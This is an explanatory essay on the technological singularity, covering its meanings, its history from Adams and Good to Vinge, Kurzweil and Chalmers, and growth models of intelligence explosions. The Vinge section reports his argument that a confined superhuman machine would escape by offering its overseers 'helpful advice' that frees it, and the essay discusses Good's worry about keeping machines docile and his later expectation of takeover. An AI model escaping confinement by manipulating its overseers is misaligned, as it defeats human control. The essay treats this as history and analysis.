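# The technological singularity: the idea, the claim that it is near, and its effect on AI policy

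## What does "the singularity" mean?

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference by saying that humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told the news site Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in".

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which machine intelligence makes progress too fast for people to follow or foresee. Writers who use the term agree on little more than that. Some mean a single event and others a long stretch of history. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) covers both with the phrase "an event or phase". Some writers require machines more intelligent than people, while others require only very fast technical change. A nearness claim is any statement that society is close to the singularity, at its start or already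 in it. Such a claim is therefore hard to judge until it is clear what the speaker means by the term.

### Infinity and the black hole

In mathematics, the simplest kind of singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a value. An example is 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is a fixed date. One year before T, the formula gives 1. A tenth of a year before, it gives 10, and a hundredth of a year before, which is less than four days, it gives 100. At T, it has no value because it would require dividing by zero. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Starting eight years before T, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, the third takes one, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining year.

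Exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, never reaches infinity at a finite date. Savings at a fixed rate of interest, for example, grow without limit, but the balance is always finite.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a "speed explosion" that follows the hyperbolic pattern. In his example, computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

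Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Chalmers himself points to physical limits. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible, and regretted that the word "singularity" had led some readers to dismiss the idea as unphysical. In his view, an infinity in a growth model shows where the model stops applying, because some factor it leaves out becomes important near that date. For example, several researchers fitted world population to the curve C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. They reported a good match, but since about 1970 the actual population has fallen below the curve.

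Physics supplied another image, the black hole, a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a typical black hole contains a singularity at its center, and many physicists take such singularities as a sign that general relativity, the current theory of gravity, is breaking down. The boundary of the black hole is the event horizon, past which an outside observer cannot see. Comparing a point in history to the center suggests that the known laws fail there, while comparing it to the horizon suggests that they still hold but that we cannot see past it.

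Writers use both images, the center of a black hole and its event horizon. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded", which is closer to the center. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) chose the horizon and added that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. A chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, also describes growth rates that stay finite but become steep enough to look vertical to people with unenhanced minds.

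### Three claims that share the name

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three of these ideas and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the claim that technology helps produce more technology, so that progress keeps speeding up and the recent past is a poor guide to the next few decades. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

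The event horizon, which Sandberg calls the prediction horizon, is a claim about what people can know. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong version, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, for example, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

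The intelligence explosion, an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, is the claim that machine intelligence would rise rapidly because each machine would help to design a better one. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence would help to produce further technology of the same kind. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

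The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI smarter than humans. Making any forecast past that point contradicts the strong event horizon claim. This one also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because it assumes that the old pace will continue after machines have taken over the design work.

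Sandberg went through the literature two years later and counted nine meanings:

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
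| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than humans come into being, by whatever route |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organization takes over, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis comes |
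| Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date |

The main groups in this list are the same as Yudkowsky's. The inflection point does not fit with the rest. It is close to the opposite of accelerating change, because it places the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends. One author whom Sandberg cites fitted a curve of this kind to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics happened about a century ago. Yudkowsky objected that this usage defines a moment without giving any reason to care about it.

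Sandberg adds distinctions that are independent of those in the table. A singularity might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It might unfold at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

Many authors use several of these meanings at once. Vinge predicts both a runaway in intelligence and the failure of existing models within a few pages, then calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Yudkowsky took the event horizon to be the original meaning. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning and uses "singularity" only for that, whether or not computers also get faster at an ever-increasing rate.

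Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as some of the models in Sandberg's survey show. In the simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence equals a + bt, so it rises by the same amount, b, every year. For a long time the machines are so far below people that hardly anyone notices their progress. Then they pass through the narrow range of human intelligence and become superintelligent without any explosion or acceleration.

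Acceleration and unpredictability can also occur without intelligent machines. An economy that reinvests all its output grows exponentially even if all its workers are ordinary humans. In a model by the researcher Kay Hamacher, unpredictability arises in a market where prices and quantities adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves, the price becomes chaotic, and a tiny error in today's figures grows until forecasts beyond a certain date are worthless.

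Much of the argument for a singularity has rested on charts of past progress, which are evidence about whether change is accelerating. Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because either could begin without a long build-up that a historian could measure.

### Levels of ability, speeds and dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Unlike a translation app, which does one job, an AGI could handle a firm's invoices one month, draft a contract the next and learn whatever other work the firm needed, as a capable new employee would.

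Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers suggests it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A pocket calculator is already far better than any accountant at long division, and a superintelligence would be that much better at tax law and diplomacy too.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable successors, repeatedly and with little human help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term only for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research further. Despite the word "self", *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that no single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop can run through a research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the gains from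 one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI labor in a laboratory does not by itself show that gains are building on each other in this way.

Researchers also use "self-improvement" for much more modest processes. The examples in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) include a model that revises its own answer and a model that trains on data it has generated. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes levels of self-improvement using a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a system changes its own code, whether or not the change helps. Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) improves performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve, much as a student who discovers a better way to study also gets better at finding the next one. As of July 2026, the paper identified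 no deployed system that had convincingly reached the strong level.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Both kinds may lead to the same level of ability, but a moderate takeoff gives people more time to respond.

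A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. How long the takeoff then lasts is a separate question. For example, someone can expect AGI within two years and a takeoff that lasts for decades.

### One case, several answers

Suppose AI systems do so much of the work in AI laboratories that a year's research now takes six months, but little changes elsewhere. The economy still grows by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. Has the singularity begun?

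AI could plausibly advance quickly in the laboratory before it changes the economy. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that AI will automate the software loop first and chip production last. Delays are also shortest in the software loop, which requires training a new model, and longest in chip production, which requires building a factory. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, can take longer still.

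If the singularity means accelerating change, whether it has begun depends on what is supposed to accelerate. Thorstad, who doubts that a singularity will happen, says any hypothesis about one must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. The acceleration has begun if the quantity is the speed of AI research, but not if it is economic output. The break in history has not come in either case.

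If the singularity means a point beyond which we can't predict the future, we mostly haven't reached it. A finance ministry can still forecast next year's tax revenue about as well as it ever could, even if AI researchers have lost confidence in their guesses about AI models two years from now.

The facts of the case do not settle whether it counts as a singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion. One doubling could be a single step, after which research runs steadily at twice its former speed. In an explosion, the systems produced by the faster research would speed it up again, and their successors would do the same. An observer would have to wait for the second and third doublings and see whether they took more or less time than the first. Hassabis uses the word "singularity" to mean the present era, so he could say yes without waiting.

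Agreeing to use the economy as the measure of the singularity would not help much either. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Tom Sanders (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to make things so cheap that GDP may fall while life gets much better. If Altman is right, GDP could stay flat or shrink during the change that people were using it to detect. Sanders also notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Lawmakers who want a trigger, meaning a measurable condition set in advance that brings a stated rule or action into force, would have to tie it to something narrower, such as the speed of AI research.

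## Where did the idea come from?

The idea that progress is outrunning people's ability to follow it is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams set it out in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoirs dated 1904. He measured social change by coal output, which by his rough figures had doubled worldwide every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of steamships. In 1905 a traveler could cross the ocean behind 30,000 horsepower, and halving that number every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams found accurate enough. He then projected the doubling forward and predicted that the new American of the twentieth century would be "a sort of God" compared with any earlier creature, and that another generation of such growth would require "a new social mind".

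Adams did not claim to be precise. He chose his formula for the earlier centuries because it was simple, and said any other would do as well. He also accepted that the growth might stop, as a plant stops growing at its full size. His account includes only human minds, which struggle to keep up as energy accelerates.

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage as a forerunner of the modern debate. Turing expected people to feel humbled even if they could keep control of the machines by switching off the power. He did not suggest there that the machines would go on to design better ones.

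The earliest use of "singularity" in this sense that later authors have found is in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's, was a mathematician who had helped to create game theory and the electronic computer. Ulam recalls that one subject they discussed was the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

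That single sentence is the whole record. It gives no date or argument and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks just before it but not here, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. In the letter that went with his draft, Ulam said he had written the obituary in haste to meet a deadline. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value. If Ulam chose the term with care, he had wild behavior in mind more than infinite growth. Von Neumann's own published writing on the subject suggests that machine intelligence was not his concern. *Can we survive technology*, his 1955 essay for Fortune, traced the crisis to a lack of room. The industrial revolution had always been able to spread over more territory, but the Earth had become too small and too poorly organized for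 it.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, developed the mechanism over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The outcome would depend on the machines, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

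Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed a route to a machine that could design a better one. Evolution needed billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie in getting as far as a small lizard. He estimated that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard, and one with that of the baby Newton only a few percent more again. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good wanted the world to end up with a single such "oracle" under the United Nations. If the first two were American and Russian, he thought they would presumably meet at a summit and decide to join together.

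The most widely quoted version of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argues that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would be left far behind. They would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

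Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines follows from his definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. To show that such a machine could be built, he offers an estimate: if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gives no argument for this. A machine might design a successor that is barely better, or take fifty years to do it. Whether there is an explosion depends on the rate of improvement, which Good does not estimate.

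The condition about docility is odd, because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, before they control it. Good thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the point. Later writers often cut the condition. Chalmers ends his quotation just before the word "provided", and Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the clause is almost always left out, along with the first sentence of Good's paper.

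That first sentence reads: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good offers little argument for it beyond a joke about the machine's value. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the same passage he says that it is uncertain whether this value is positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. Barrat connects the opening with the Cold War. In his account, Good saw dangers such as the nuclear arms race and believed that only better thinking would get people out of them.

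Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. His argument for the explosion had never established whether the machine would be docile, so he could reverse his conclusion without changing that argument.

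Most of the 1965 paper is about how to build the machine. Good expected a very large artificial neural network, taught by positive and negative reinforcement and highly skilled with language. This describes the leading systems of 2026 fairly well, although he also imagined the artificial neurons communicating by tiny radio transmitters.

### Vinge and the wall across the future

Vernor Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the main passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the center of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar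 future, and that to set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress. His own novels used similar devices. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, suspended animation carries the characters past the period in which the singularity seems to have happened. For his later space operas, he told Strange Horizons, he invented zones of space that limit how far progress can go.

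The paper that Vinge gave at a NASA symposium in 1993 turned this into an argument. Good had considered one way to reach superhuman intelligence, and Vinge listed four:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

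Vinge thought that linking people to computers might be much easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so he thought a machine built from scratch might turn out gentler than an enhanced person.

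Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, Vinge argued, because every variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He expected prediction to fail at that point because every rule people use for forecasting comes from that past. Vinge thought speed would be the smaller part of the change. A dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would probably never arrive at a human insight. He called a mind that differs from ours in more than speed "strongly superhuman", and complained that most speculation was only about sped-up humans.

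Vinge admits that this is reasoning by analogy. It also doesn't show that we can predict nothing, since he makes several confident forecasts about how people and superhuman machines would deal with each other. He says Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argues that confining it would fail. If you were locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you, over the years you would find some "helpful advice" to give them that incidentally set you free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competition would favor the unsafe models. Laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Vinge believed nobody could foresee life after the singularity, but he was nearly certain that it would come if it was possible at all.

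He did say what would happen if he was wrong. If critics of machine intelligence were right, or the brain was far more powerful than people assumed, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Some computers would be very powerful, but no machine would ever become conscious.

### From Moravec's curve to Kurzweil's law

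Vinge based his timing on hardware, drawing on the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and extended the curve of computer power to see when the two would meet. According to Vinge, Moravec estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's computing power, and most participants in an August 1992 workshop agreed.

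The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing power. Some people at that workshop thought the biggest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people had assumed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66. Even with equal hardware, someone would still have to develop the software, which Vinge expected to take many false starts.

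Ray Kurzweil replaced the single curve with a general law, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to progress faster. Biological evolution made humans, humans made technology, and people now use technology to make the next technology. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially. He argues that people miss this because they expect the future to change at the pace they have most recently experienced.

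*Reinventing humanity* says that the rate at which major innovations replace one another doubles every decade, and predicts that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. The arithmetic is right if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. With smooth doubling, the total is nearer 15,000. Half of the progress falls in the 2090s, so the 20,000-year figure depends on the doubling continuing without a break for a hundred years.

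Adams had used the same ten-year doubling a century earlier and called it a convenience, but Kurzweil called it a law. The feedback he describes is real, since engineers use computers to help design chips, but it doesn't determine how fast progress doubles. The doubling is also hard to check because there is no agreed unit for a "year of progress". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, singles out this move from a historical trend to the claim that a Singularity is inevitable and coming soon.

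Kurzweil differed from Good and Vinge in mood as well as method. He opens *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding the essay, and insists that he is serious. Good and Vinge had both given dates for an event that might destroy humanity. Kurzweil describes a merger in which people combine their brain power with that of their computers and think in ways they can scarcely contemplate today. This is close to Vinge's third route. It makes Good's condition look less pressing, because people who have become part of the machine seem to have less reason to ask whether it is docile.

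### Chalmers's premises

Until 2010 most of this discussion took place in popular books, on internet forums and at privately organized workshops. Chalmers thought academics had stayed away because the subject seemed so speculative. He rebuilt Good's reasoning as a formal argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
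2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument allows far more time than those of Vinge and Kurzweil.

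Chalmers supports premise 1, the equivalence premise, mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that the AI need not be a computer in the usual sense. If the brain relies on some exotic physical process, engineers can try to use that process too. The philosopher John Searle had argued that an emulation might not have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence by behavior alone, because a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. His replies leave open the objection that the brain is not a mechanism at all.

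Chalmers supports premise 2, the extension premise, by arguing that computer technology keeps advancing, so a machine that reaches the human level is unlikely to stop exactly there. Premise 3, the amplification premise, is a tighter version of Good's step. A machine more intelligent than any human can design a better machine than any human can. Humans designed this one, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

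The tightened version still has a gap. The series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises forever but never reaches 2. Likewise, for repeated gains in intelligence to produce machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, the gains must not shrink too quickly. The argument also requires a scale on which intelligence can double or grow by a tenth. Chalmers initially assumes such a scale, but accepts that others may deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing.

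Chalmers's defeaters are the most useful part of his scheme for policy. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He names disinclination, active prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war. He deliberately does not count everything that might block a singularity, because his conclusion would then be the almost empty claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If machines cannot get much smarter, premise 3 is false, and no defeater is involved. He concedes that limits on resources fall somewhere between defeaters and reasons to reject the premise.

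Chalmers separates what people could build from what they will choose to build. Vinge had treated these as one question when he argued that competition would defeat any law against building such machines. Chalmers counts an effective ban as a "defeater", something that would prevent a singularity, and the theory of AI cannot be used to estimate how likely such a ban is. He later replied to 26 commentaries on the article, by which time academics were no longer silent about the idea.

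### The explosion without the word

By then the people most worried about an intelligence explosion were moving away from the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a short statement of its views, it had already rejected most of what Kurzweil had made the word stand for. It did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and it suspected that AI would require new insight into software, not just Moore's law. It wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It warned that an AI without malice might still divert scarce resources that people need to survive. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, avoids measuring intelligence by a single score and defines greater-than-human intelligence as the ability to achieve goals more effectively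 than humans in a wider range of environments.

Nick Bostrom came out of transhumanism, the movement for radically improving human bodies and minds, and co-founded its world association in 1998, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts. In discussing humanity's future, Bostrom (2009) put "singularity" in quotation marks and attributed the prediction to Kurzweil. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide public and treated control of the machine as the central problem. In the subtitle of *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article on Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) asked whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Good had put almost the same alternatives to IBM in 1959.

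The safety researchers kept Good's mechanism and made his condition about docility, which he had put at the end of a sentence, their central concern. They dropped the charts and, mostly, the confident dates. This made it easier to consider the argument without thinking of Kurzweil, and perhaps without thinking of religion.

### The "rapture of the nerds"

Critics call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief of many evangelical Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven. They use the name because the singularity appears to offer people who like computers the same things: a great day coming soon, a power beyond understanding, and eternal life.

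Several texts on the singularity use religious language. Adams wrote of "a sort of God" and Good of a deus ex machina. Vinge's paper mentions benevolent gods and says that immortality would be achievable. It ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that God is what mind becomes once we can no longer comprehend it. Readers noticed the tone early. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records a 1994 magazine that treated excited talk of the Singularity as the symptom of an illness, and a 2011 *New Yorker* writer who heard Kurzweil speak of it "in accents both ominous and worshipful".

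The resemblance to religion does not refute the argument. To reject Chalmers's conclusion, a critic has to deny one of his premises, and the hopes of people who accept those premises are not evidence about whether a machine can design a better machine. In 1930, a forecast that a single bomb would destroy a city would also have sounded like scripture, and it would have been correct. Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of communication and control in machines and animals, made the comparison in the other direction in an essay of the 1960s. He used what he had learned about machines to think about knowledge, power and worship, without asking the reader to believe anything first.

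The comparison bears on how much to trust the believers. People who badly want something tend to think it likely, and people who think it inevitable have no reason to look for signs that it isn't coming. This concern applies more to Kurzweil than to Good, who thought from the start that extermination was possible, or to Chalmers, who allows that people might decide not to go ahead. The Singularity Institute said of its own work that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. In the idea's favor, Vinge told Strange Horizons that people who think about technical progress mostly come to it independently. A critic could answer that they all grew up with the same older story.

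### The word returns

In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI published an essay titled *The Gentle Singularity*, and other company leaders have since taken up the term. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. His speech, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), quotes Vinge's original 1993 paper on how superhuman intelligence will speed up progress and make existing models useless.

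Clark defines the singularity as AI making science and technology move so fast that humans find it hard to keep up. This is closer to Ulam's sentence about von Neumann than to Vinge's view that without superhuman minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches". Vinge also predicted the end of the human era in his abstract, and argued in the paper that nobody could confine the machines. Clark told his audience to expect great wealth and potentially great peril, but he spent most of the speech on how countries could share the benefits. He said he would write about the risks in later issues of his newsletter.

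## Under what conditions would progress run away?

Machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion only if they improved quickly enough. Good did not estimate the rate of improvement, but mathematicians and economists have since worked out what it would have to be.

### Doublings that add up to a date

Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7 and the fourth about 6.1. Let S be the total time in months for all the doublings. Those after the first take 0.8S in total, so S = 12 + 0.8S, which gives S = 60 and means that infinitely many doublings would happen within 60 months.

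If each doubling takes as long as the last, growth is exponential and there is no date at which it becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, growth never stops but keeps slowing down.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 8-fold growth | 1,000-fold growth | Million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 29 months | 54 months | 59 months |
| 100 percent | 36 months | 10 years | 20 years |
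| 120 percent | 44 months | 26 years | 187 years |

The three paths look much alike at first. After an eightfold increase in ability, an observer has only three doublings to compare and, if the data are noisy, could easily mistake one path for another.

Doublings can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. Suppose the first takes 12 months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The first 60 months then contain 82 doublings, but the total time still grows without limit, so ability is finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states the general rule that the times between generations must add up to a finite sum, while the gains must add up to infinity. If the times don't have a finite sum, no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity. A large gain also doesn't guarantee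 a short wait for the next one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that the resources needed to check each improvement may rise as improvements continue.

For growth that is continuous instead of coming in steps, the usual equation is

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and calculus gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

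T = 1/(ε × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start and T is the time from then on. In the 80 percent example, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which makes ε about 0.32. The starting growth rate is about 0.62 a year, so T is 1/(0.32 × 0.62), or five years. With the same start and an ε of 0.01, T would be about 160 years. Any positive ε leads to infinity on paper, but a small one leaves it so far off that it hardly matters.

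### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*, in which they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula for population divides about 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday raised to the power 0.99. This is almost exactly the hyperbola C/(T − t), which corresponds to an ε of about 1. Each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long.

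They expected this pattern because humans can talk to one another and cooperate. In most species, crowding makes individuals compete and slows growth, but a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment and might therefore grow faster. Their curve typically missed the data by about 7 percent. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

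According to TIME, von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population growth and did not believe that the number of people would become infinite. He said our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." The article proposed holding the population steady by reducing the average family to a little over two children.

For a generation, the real population ran slightly ahead of the curve. The formula gives 4.7 billion for 1987, when about 5 billion people were alive, and that year Stuart Umpleby published an update titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had already peaked in the late 1960s, around the time Sandberg gives for the break in similar curves, and the population fell below the formula's curve in the 1990s. The predicted date of doomsday has now passed. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the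 start of 2026, when the world had a little over 8 billion.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failed prediction to the model's lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would eventually have stopped population growth, but growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children as countries became richer and fewer children died, not because of hunger. The world average is now a little over two children per woman. The formula assumed that more people would produce better living conditions, and that better conditions would produce still more people. The second assumption turned out to be wrong, though nothing in two thousand years of data had shown that it would.

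### When AI does the research

For AI, the corresponding loop is that better AI does more research and more research produces better AI. Economists usually describe it with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the growth rate of technology is

Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

Ȧ is another way of writing dA/dt, and L is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 71 percent as fast once technology has doubled.

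With human researchers, nothing in this equation makes L grow when A grows. A better algorithm does not produce more people with PhDs. But if AI does the research, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest case L is proportional to A, and putting A in place of L gives

Ȧ/A = A^(λ−β)

This is the earlier equation with ε equal to λ − β, so progress runs away only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 1.74 because there is more research labor, and by 0.71 because new ideas are harder to find. Together these raise the growth rate by a factor of 1.23, so the next doubling takes 81 percent as long as the last one. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the next doubling takes 123 percent as long, and progress slows even though machines are doing all the research.

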